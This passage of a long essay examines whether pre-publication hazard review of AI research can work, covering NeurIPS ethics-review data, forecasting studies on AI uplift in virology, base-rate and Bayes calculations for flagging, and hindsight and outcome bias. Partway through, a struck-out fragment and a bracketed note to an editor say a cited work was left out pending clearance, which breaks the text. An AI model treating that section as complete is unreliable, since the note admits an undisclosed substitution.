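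Reviewers flagged papers for many reasons besides misuse. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues count 265 flagged papers across the conference, 52 of them for harmful applications or effects. Others were flagged over privacy, consent or plagiarism, and some reviewers flagged papers they just thought were badly presented. Clearer instructions would probably have raised agreement between reviewers. But when the organisers searched the submissions for keywords late in the process, they also found papers that reviewers should have flagged and hadn't, including work on generating faces and voices. Deepfakes had been in the news for more than three years by 2021, so reviewers were missing papers on technology whose misuse was already well known.

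Specialists agreed more often than the ordinary reviewers. NeurIPS had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and tried to assign two to each flagged paper. Going by the published percentages, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of the papers that received two ethics reviews, and they split over another 26%. If they had ticked the "no issue" box at random, at the same overall rate, they would have split over about half. However, the specialists had an easier job, because someone had already picked out the papers and often named the problem. The following year, according to NeurIPS, 103 of the 419 papers flagged in the main part of the conference had no apparent ethical issue.

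These results probably apply in part to a laboratory that reviews its own research. A small, trained team that looks only for misuse should be more consistent than thousands of volunteers who are given a box to tick. But the team would still depend on someone noticing which papers to send it, which was the weakest step at NeurIPS.

### Can reviewers tell which papers will matter?

A basic result can do much harm only if people use it, so a reviewer who can't predict which papers will be influential will have trouble predicting which will be dangerous. There is good evidence on influence because citations are easy to count.

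Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which accepted 414 papers, including the one that introduced GANs. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they compared each accepted paper's average reviewer score with the logarithm of its citation count seven years later. The correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from no correlation.

The main score measured quality, which may differ from influence, but the 2014 reviewers also answered a separate question about whether a paper could have a major impact on part of the field. Those answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, so they accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation with citations, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier to judge and to build on.

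The reviewers were better at recognising weak papers. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the rejected submissions, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22 between reviewers' scores and citations. But one rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

These correlations probably understate the reviewers' ability a little. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and such a narrow range lowers the correlation even for a good judge. Citations also measure interest from other researchers, while a criminal may use a paper that hardly anyone cites. Still, predicting impact was much easier than reviewing for hazards. The reviewers were judging work in their own field over a period of a few years, and they did not have to predict what anyone would do with the result. Experts who can barely predict whether their colleagues will use a method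 are unlikely to be good at predicting whether criminals will.

### Forecasts about biology, in both directions

Professional and serious amateur forecasters keep better records than reviewers do. The most relevant tests of their forecasts concern biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

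Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the virologists. By the experts' own estimates, then, a fivefold increase in risk that they had expected in the next decade had already happened.

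In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. The non-profit group Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, three of which it treated as essential. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many beginners in each group would complete all three essential tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

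| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two actual success rates correspond to about five people and four, so the trial can't rule out that the models helped somewhat, but it does show that they didn't raise success to anywhere near 27%. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though Parry and colleagues caution that there were only 17 of them and that the differences between groups are noisy. One plausible explanation for the virologists' error is that, after years of practice, they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

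The two studies suggest that experts expected a model with expert knowledge to arrive later than it did, and were too quick to assume that such knowledge would make a beginner competent. In a hazard review, predicting when a complement will arrive is a separate judgement from predicting what people will manage to do with it. A reviewer who made both mistakes might land near the right answer by luck, since the first makes the danger look too distant and the second makes it look too large.

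The result changed the forecasters' opinions only slightly. When 65 of them answered again three months later, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of beginners with language models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure looks low, given how badly a similar group had misjudged the speed of progress on the virology test.

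### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Forecasts of AI capabilities matter to a reviewer because models are the most common complement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the scores models reached. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking and the one most relevant to misuse, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. With only a handful of tests, this one result is not enough to establish a pattern.

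A laboratory probably can't ensure that it foresees harm just by hiring the right kind of forecaster. Superforecasters beat the specialists in predicting the results of Active Site's trial, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's virology study, superforecasters and experts alike expected model progress to take years longer than it did. Past experience may have been more useful for predicting how beginners cope with laboratory work than for predicting how fast models would improve, and people reviewing the hazards of basic AI research have to judge both.

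### What became of the 2018 warnings?

A reviewer has to forecast what people will do with a model, but benchmarks measure only the model itself. The best-known attempt at such a forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues that looks ahead to about 2023.

| Misuse described in 2018 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Imitating people's voices for fraud | Criminals had used a synthetic voice to pose as a chief executive by 2019 |
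| Fake video of politicians | It exists, but most early deepfakes were pornographic |
| Automated propaganda | OpenAI reported stopping five operations that used its models in May 2024, none with a large audience |
| Automated hacking | Anthropic reported a largely automated campaign in November 2025, and British officials saw a marked rise in attacks using AI agents from September 2026 |
| Crashing self-driving cars with adversarial examples | No known criminal case |
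| Attacks by swarms of thousands of tiny drones | No known case |

The list was fairly accurate. Four of the six misuses have happened, and the other two involve physical attacks, which need equipment as well as software. The timing was less accurate, because the clearest evidence of automated propaganda and hacking dates from after 2023. The report also omitted prompt injection, which nobody had yet described.

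Calling the 2018 report a successful forecast would be generous, though. It gave no probabilities, so its accuracy can't be calculated, and a prediction as broad as "more automated hacking" was likely to come true. The report could also cover whichever dangers seemed most likely across all of AI, whereas a reviewer has to assess a single paper without a list of possible dangers. Someone who had read the report closely could have predicted AI-generated propaganda and still had no reason to connect it with a paper on scaling laws.

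### Can software help?

Several groups have built tools to help people anticipate harm. The simplest approach is to use a language model as the reviewer. Hashemi and colleagues had three models rate machine-written plans for harmful research. The models' ratings agreed closely on how harmful each plan would be, but differed on whether it was feasible and technically sound. Reviewers most need help with those last two judgements, because it is usually easy to see that a mass disinformation campaign would be bad and much harder to say whether a particular dataset would help anyone run one. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

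Hashemi and colleagues conclude that credible assessments of dual-use research still need human judges. They may be right, but disagreement alone doesn't establish this, since the two NeurIPS committees also rarely flagged the same papers. A fairer comparison would give the same papers to models and people and check both sets of judgments against later events. It could use old papers, but a model's training data may describe what happened after they were published.

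Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, instead try to learn from past failures. Their system holds 2,034 reported AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. When a user describes a new product, it ranks the old incidents by how relevant they seem, using features such as the type of technology, the setting and the people affected. A language model acting as judge rated the system's choices above those of a more generic method 86% of the time, and 85% of the time for products from a later period that the system had not trained on.

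The second figure reflects only which list of incidents looked more useful to the judge. The judge did not check whether the products went on to cause similar incidents, so the figure does not show that the system predicted harm. The training had the same limitation, because the system learned from relevance ratings supplied by another language model. The data might support a stronger test. The collection contains 9,688 products recorded by October 2024 and 1,688 incidents added since, so someone could look for later incidents involving those products and check whether the system had identified the right precedents. Even then, the method could not assess a new scaling law, because it needs a product with users and a setting.

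Other tools help people think of more possibilities. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible effects of an AI product, with or without help from AI. Some teams used a "futures wheel", in which participants write down a development, add its direct consequences around it, and then add the consequences of those. AI assistance improved the assessments of a chatbot companion but made little difference to those of a system for allocating donated kidneys, a task that required specialist knowledge. Participants also used the AI less when coming up with ideas than later, when organising the ideas and deciding what to do about them.

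The workshops measured whether ideas were plausible and original, and nobody knows yet which will come true. The ideas are still useful for a hazard review, because an estimate of expected harm leaves out any misuse that no one thinks of. But a longer list brings more false alarms unless the reviewer can also judge which items are likely, and the trial did not test whether participants could do that.

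### Is foresight better for applied work and near-term harms?

Reviewers may well do much better than these results suggest when the work is applied and the possible harms are close at hand. A voice-cloning tool, for example, has an obvious misuse, and fewer things have to happen before someone can carry it out. Whatever else the misuse requires already exists, so reviewers can try the tool instead of having to imagine it. If reviewers do perform better on such work, poor results for basic research would not be a reason to abandon hazard review in general.

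The 2020 impact statements seem consistent with this. Ashurst and colleagues found that authors declined to discuss consequences in 25% of theory papers, compared with 2% of papers on applications. Statements were also longer for applications, averaging 203 words compared with 117 for theory. However, NeurIPS had told authors they could write "not applicable" for very theoretical work, so the gap partly reflects the instructions. Both comparisons also measure how willing authors were to make predictions, not how accurate those predictions were.

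The other evidence on applied work is less encouraging. Do and colleagues interviewed only applied researchers, and nearly all had been surprised by the consequences of their work or had at least seen some they did not intend. The papers Happe and Cito audited were highly applied, yet more than two fifths never mentioned misuse. But OpenAI named the right misuses for language models in 2019 and again in 2020, and the 2018 report did the same for several technologies. Both efforts involved looking for harm, while most of the researchers in the interviews and the audit had other things to do. So harm is probably easier to name in applied work, provided that somebody tries.

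Forecasters must also predict how soon a harm will arrive and how large it will be, and they do this only somewhat better over short periods. Forecasts of AI progress over about a year were mostly close, whereas most forecasters placed the virology capability years too late. But the results of the laboratory trial surprised most forecasters, even though it was already under way when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions. The trial tested a specific practical task using models that existed at the time. The median forecast was nearly twice the true figure for beginners without language models, and five times too high for beginners with them. The first error seems to have been fairly small because forecasters had experience of how beginners learn, but nobody had comparable experience of beginners working with an AI.

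## What does the rarity of hazardous results do to a review's accuracy?

Even reviewers with much better foresight than these forecasters would raise mostly false alarms, because so few papers are hazardous. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers and 10 of them would contribute to serious misuse. The base rate, the share of reviewed papers that are hazardous, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that reviewers flag 70% of the hazardous papers (their sensitivity), which is probably generous for basic research, and clear 95% of the harmless ones (their specificity).

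| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 7 | 500 | 507 |
| **Cleared** | 3 | 9,490 | 9,493 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 7 of the 507 flagged papers, or 1.4%, are hazardous. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). The reviewers also miss 3 hazardous papers.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer for any other figures. If *b* is the base rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

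*PPV = (b × Se) / (b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp))*

The fraction of flagged papers that are hazardous is the share of all papers that reviewers flag correctly, divided by the total share they flag, correctly or wrongly. The share flagged wrongly is much larger here than the share flagged correctly, because harmless papers outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. Reviewers can therefore raise this fraction far more by recognising harmless papers than by catching the last few hazardous ones.

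| Change to the review | Papers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 507 | 1.4% | 3 |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 510 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 107 | 6.5% | 3 |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 17 | 41% | 3 |

In practice, raising one of the two rates tends to lower the other. Reviewers can easily raise their specificity by demanding stronger evidence before they flag anything, but they will then miss more of the hazardous results.

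The share of papers that reviewers flag also limits how accurate their flags can be. If they flag 5% of papers and only 0.1% are hazardous, at most one flag in 50 can be correct, however good the reviewers are.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a review. The reviewers in the example make the right decision on 95% of papers, but someone who cleared everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

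A flag still raises the chance that a paper is hazardous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 72, and a clearance lowers it to about 1 in 3,200. Whether 1 in 72 is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When is a flag reason enough to withhold a paper?

Let *p* be the probability that a paper is hazardous, *c* the cost of wrongly withholding a harmless paper, and *h* the harm of wrongly publishing a hazardous one. Withholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and publishing has an expected cost of *p* × *h*. A laboratory should withhold when the second is larger, which rearranges to

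*p > c / (c + h)*

If publishing a hazardous paper is as bad as withholding a harmless one, the laboratory should withhold only papers that are more likely than not to be hazardous. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance of hazard is enough to justify withholding. In the example, a flagged paper has a 1.4% chance of being hazardous, so withholding it is justified only if publishing a hazardous paper is at least 71 times as bad as withholding a harmless one.

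The same rule applies to the 9,493 papers that the reviewers cleared. Three of them are hazardous, so the laboratory should withhold all the cleared papers if *h* is more than about 3,160 times *c*. The review can therefore change a decision only when the ratio of *h* to *c* is between 71 and 3,160. The laboratory should publish every paper if the ratio is lower and none if it is higher.

Some of the harm would happen even if the paper were withheld, so *h* should include only the harm that withholding prevents. If attackers would do 80% of the harm without the paper, the total harm has to be about 357 times *c*, five times the earlier figure.

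Milder measures need less justification. Suppose that a three-month delay causes a twentieth of the loss that withholding the paper would, and prevents a quarter as much harm. The delay is then justified if the total preventable harm is at least 14 times *c*. A flag that is usually wrong may therefore justify delaying a paper or reading it again, even when it doesn't justify suppressing it.

### Why the threshold supports both sides

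People who favour caution can point out that 500 false alarms may be worth accepting. Suppose that wrongly withholding a paper costs $100,000 and that each hazardous paper would add $100 million of harm. The false alarms then cost $50 million, while the seven correct flags prevent $700 million of harm. A low positive predictive value is therefore not enough by itself to rule out withholding flagged papers. Doctors accept many false alarms when they screen for a deadly cancer, provided that the follow-up tests are safe.

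Defenders of open publication can use the same figures. The $50 million cost is close to certain, because 500 groups of researchers would lose their papers and everyone who might have built on them would lose too. The $700 million benefit is a forecast. If it contains the same four threefold errors as the earlier estimate of expected harm, and all four make it too high, the true benefit is about $8.6 million and the policy loses money.

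I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶a̶l̶s̶o̶ ̶t̶o̶o̶ ̶e̶a̶s̶y̶

[Note to the editor, to delete along with the struck-out fragment above, which is a slip: this section leaves out Kalluri et al., because the researcher's note asks for your clearance first. CSET's figures stand in for it.]

Anyone who assumes that misuse would be catastrophic enough to make *h* more than 3,160 times *c* has no use for these reviewers, because the rule would then withhold even the papers they clear. For basic research, *c* can also be enormous. Most papers find few readers, but the generality that makes a method such as chain-of-thought prompting useful to attackers also puts it in thousands of harmless products. Reviewers who consider a paper's worst possible misuse should therefore also consider its best possible use.

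Many AI researchers who support review also seem to value openness highly. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publication. But 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. If those answers are typical, at least 43% of researchers support review and also think the high-level description must always be shared. For a scaling law or a prompting method, that description is the result, so the review these researchers support could hardly ever withhold such work.

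Biology journals have behaved in much the same way. Some of their hardest cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function*, editors almost always published such papers in full, often after asking for more detail about safety precautions. They had little choice, because US policy since 1985 had required fundamental research to be either open or classified. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists several famous disputes, including the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox, all of which ended in favour of publication. If papers like these did not meet the threshold for withholding, few papers on general AI methods will.

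### Screening in two stages

One way to reduce false alarms is to review all the papers quickly, then re-examine the flagged ones carefully. Suppose specialists re-examine the 507 flagged papers in the example and correctly identify 90% of the hazardous ones and 95% of the harmless ones. They would keep about 31 flags, of which about 6 would be correct. The positive predictive value would rise from 1.4% to 20%, and the specialists would read only a twentieth of all the papers.

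The second stage cannot recover hazardous papers that the first stage cleared, so misses can only increase, here from 3 to nearly 4. A laboratory can reduce misses by having the first stage flag more papers. If the first stage caught 95% of hazardous papers and cleared 80% of harmless ones, the two stages together would miss 1 or 2. But the specialists would have to read about 2,000 papers, and only 8% of the papers they flagged would be hazardous.

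These figures also depend on the two stages making unrelated mistakes. If both groups worry about the same alarming words, the specialists will uphold many of the false alarms. If they cleared only half of the harmless papers sent to them, the positive predictive value would be 2.5%, hardly better than after one stage.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried a two-stage screen on 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post work before peer review. First, a program searched titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals, along with related technical and policy terms. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the most recent 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could make a pathogen more virulent. It scored each paper three times, and the screen flagged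 any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

A keyword search takes little effort, but it finds only hazards that someone has already listed. To check for misses, Sharma and colleagues had models score 500 random papers that the search had excluded. The average score was just 0.02, which suggests that the search missed few obvious hazards. But even if none of the 500 was hazardous, the true share among excluded papers could be as high as 0.6% (3 divided by the sample size), or about 300 of the roughly 50,000 excluded. The check also relied on titles and abstracts, as the search did, so it would not reveal a danger described only in the methods section.

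In the second stage, GPT-4.1 scored the same paper consistently enough for tentative conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria. It was least consistent about how to make or weaponise an agent, the details a reviewer would most want to know about. Its average score on the screened papers was 1.16, while another model's was 0.19, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model a laboratory uses.

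A first stage would be harder to build for basic AI research than for biology, where researchers can at least start from official lists of pathogens. A list of dangerous words would not have flagged LoRA, for example.

### What can a track record show?

Hazardous papers are so rare that a laboratory would struggle to measure how well its reviewers catch them. Suppose it somehow learned the truth about all 10,000 papers and found that its reviewers had caught 7 of the 10 hazardous ones. The 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity, by Wilson's standard method for small samples, would run from about 40% to 89%, so the reviewers might miss more than half of all hazardous papers or only one in nine.

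Narrowing that range to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 320 hazardous papers, which means reviewing about 320,000 papers at this base rate. If one team catches 70% of hazardous papers and another catches 50%, each would have to review about 93,000 papers to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Years without a known misuse should also make us only slightly more confident that a laboratory's reviewers are skilled. If the laboratory publishes 500 papers at a base rate of 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that none of them is hazardous. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore have a 61% chance of missing nothing, compared with 86% for the reviewers from the example.

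Real laboratories have even less evidence of how accurate their reviews are, since they never learn whether the papers they withhold were hazardous. People who predict which software flaws attackers will exploit have thousands of outcomes to learn from, but hazard reviewers have nothing comparable. They could test themselves on planted papers with known hazards, though this would mostly measure how well they recognise dangers somebody has already thought of.

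### How rare are hazardous results?

All of these calculations depend on a base rate that nobody has measured. Biologists have considered dual-use research for longer than AI researchers have, but they have few records of it. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, only nine (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years.

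That figure is for journals, and the share of manuscripts must be far smaller. If each journal had received 200 manuscripts a year (an invented number) and the nine had seen one case each, the rate would be about 1 in 17,000. Editors may also have failed to recognise some cases. One editor had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term, and only 7.7% of the journals had a written policy. Funders' records don't provide the missing rate either. Three large British funders began reviewing grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little became public about how these assessments worked in practice.

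The bioRxiv screen gives much higher figures. Of the 1,000 papers that GPT-4.1 scored, the screen flagged 232 on at least one criterion. It flagged 114 on criteria for what US policy calls dual-use research of concern, and 13 on all three groups of criteria, the other two being potential pandemic pathogens and excessive technical detail. If the 1,000 are typical of the 2,361 papers left after exclusions, and the excluded papers contain nothing hazardous, the three counts equal about 1%, 0.5% and 0.06% of all the preprints.

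But Sharma and colleagues measured what the papers discuss, and they say clearly that this does not measure misuse. One paper they flagged studies how a bat coronavirus infects human cells, which public health researchers need to know to judge the risk of an outbreak. The share of these papers that will ever contribute to an attack is probably far below even 0.5%.

In AI, the answer depends even more on the definition. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted computer-vision papers on tasks that could help someone monitor people, such as recognising faces or counting crowds. These made up between about 5% and 8% of English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. Many of these methods have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs, so the share that contributes to repression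 is lower. But the most common tasks in the field were general-purpose ones that could improve many applications, including surveillance, so counting every paper that surveillance systems build on would give a much higher figure.

### How far back should the blame go?

In the 1960s, two US government agencies faced a similar problem when they tried to establish how much useful technology owes to basic research. The Department of Defense took 20 weapons and other military systems, from missiles to a night-vision scope, and asked what was new in each compared with its predecessor. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists traced the new features back to 710 "events", each of which began with a novel idea. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that only 0.3% of the events came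 from undirected basic research.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached the opposite conclusion. It traced five innovations, including the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill, and found that all of them originated in research with no practical mission. Such research accounted for about 70% of the events the study identified.

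Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Project Hindsight covered only work done since the Second World War, roughly 20 years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. About 70% of the basic research events in TRACES had happened at least 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would have excluded most of them. Hindsight also left out older knowledge that a weapon shared with its predecessor, such as Newton's laws, and its final report says that it did not examine the role of basic science. The agencies also had their own interests, since the National Science Foundation pays for basic research and the Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending produced better weapons.

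Hazard reviewers also have to choose how far back to trace a harm. If we trace deepfakes back a few years, we find LoRA and Stable Diffusion, but if we go back several decades, we find most of the important work on neural networks, and nearly every influential basic paper counts as hazardous. A base rate therefore means little without a time limit and a rule for how much difference a paper must have made to the harm.

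Both American studies also worked backwards from technologies that succeeded. They measured what share of the research behind an innovation was basic, whereas a reviewer needs to know what share of basic research leads to a harmful use. The first share can be 70% even if the second is tiny, and the studies can't show the second because they didn't count basic research that led nowhere. The famous cases in AI also leave out such research.

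As a rough guess, suppose that 100 of the more than one million AI papers published in the past decade contributed to serious misuse as directly as LoRA did. The base rate would then be at most 0.01%, a tenth of the figure in the example. The table shows how the example's reviewers would perform under each definition.

| What counts as hazardous | Base rate | Share of flags that would be correct |
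|---|---|---|
| A computer-vision paper on a surveillance task | 5% to 8% | 42% to 55% |
| A biology preprint that meets any of the 17 criteria | 1% | 13% |
| A biology preprint that meets a dual-use criterion | 0.5% | 7% |
| A biology preprint that meets all three groups of criteria | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| An AI paper that contributes to misuse as directly as LoRA (a guess) | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The same reviewers could report that half of their flags are correct or that hardly any are, depending on what they count as a correct flag. Their skill would also vary with that definition, because it is much easier to see that a paper is about recognising faces than to predict that someone will misuse it.

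A laboratory can raise the base rate by choosing which papers to review. Papers that release working attack code are much more likely to be hazardous than AI papers in general, so a flag on one is more likely to be correct. Basic research papers have few features like this that signal a hazard, so their reviewers face the lowest base rate and the most false alarms.

The base rate can also rise after publication. Suppose stronger models made 100 of the 10,000 papers hazardous instead of 10. If the reviewers had flagged 70% of those 100, 12% of their flags would be correct and *h* would need to be only 7 times *c*. But they would probably have flagged a much smaller share of the extra 90, because those papers looked harmless when the reviewers read them.

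## How does knowing the outcome distort our view of past reviews?

Hazardous results are so rare that people arguing about past reviews keep returning to the same few papers, whose outcomes they already know. Once people know an outcome, they tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also seldom hear about a paper's review unless the paper went on to matter, so the cases they remember are far from representative.

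### One war with four endings

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the first experiments on hindsight bias. Students read a 150-word passage about a real but obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, the passage ended with a sentence stating that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of those groups received a false ending. Everyone then used the facts in the passage to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

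| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, students who read that an outcome had happened thought it had been more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

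The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale, students who read no ending rated this fact 4.3, those who read that the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues' remark that smooth scaling curves might hide qualitative changes now reads like a warning, while their conjecture in the same paper that performance would level off is easy to overlook.

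In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction made almost no difference. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and the error was 8.7 points. Someone judging a past hazard review has a similar task, because they know the outcome and must estimate what reviewers thought without knowing it.

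Reviewers can't rely on their own memories. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. After the trips, participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

### How large is the effect?

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results roughly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability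 than about 65% of those who don't know it.

Attempts to replicate the original work have had mixed results. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant difference in a sample of 431 Brazilians, with an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons pooled. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. So the bias in judging a real review may well be smaller than average and is unlikely to make a remote possibility look certain.

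### A flood, judged before and after

Even a small bias can reverse a decision when the evidence is close to the threshold for acting. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran the experiment that most resembles judging a hazard review. They divided 76 Stanford undergraduates into three groups, and each group heard a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the water beneath it. A flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

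One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The other two heard almost identical evidence at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to judge whether the city had been negligent, based only on what it could have known beforehand.

At the hearing, 24% of participants wanted to hire the operator. At the trials, 57% held the city liable for not having hired one. With so few participants, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The gap was probably so large partly because the evidence was fairly balanced. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, though it had never risen as high as the new bridge. A participant whose estimate of the risk rose from 8% to 12% would have reached the opposite decision.

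The comparison isn't perfect, because a trial, unlike a planning hearing, invites people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the group at the hearing may have been the one that was wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, a possibility they call "foresight bias". If hazard reviewers have this bias too, some of the harsh later judgements of their decisions are correct.

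### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. It differs from hindsight bias because it can occur even when everybody agrees on what the probabilities were. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when told that the man survived and −0.05 when told that he died.

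Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The ending changed their evaluations of the decision by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, at least twice the average effect for hindsight bias. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations.

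Writing down a probability prevents anyone from misremembering it, but the reviewer can still be judged unfairly. Suppose a reviewer clears 100 papers, correctly giving each a 1% chance of contributing to serious misuse, and suppose that risk is low enough to justify publication. On average, one of the 100 will contribute to serious misuse. That paper may lead to an inquiry, while nobody will look into the other 99.

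### What reduces the bias?

Most attempts to reduce hindsight bias have failed. In one of the two trial recordings, Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn participants about hindsight and ask them to think of ways events might have gone differently. This made no measurable difference, as 56% of that group held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski also list earlier experiments in which researchers urged people to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers or told them about the bias, all without success. A few studies reduced the bias by making people state reasons why other outcomes could have occurred, which takes more effort than imagining those outcomes. But Guilbault and colleagues found that, taken together, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report less bias than other studies.

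In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. A more reliable approach is to hide the outcome from whoever is judging. The legal scholars Wexler and Schopp proposed splitting trials so that the jury deciding on negligence would not learn what had happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete cure, but impractical, because a jury can guess that there would be no trial without an accident. Hiding the outcome is easier when judging past hazard reviews, because an auditor can mix harmless papers with hazardous ones.

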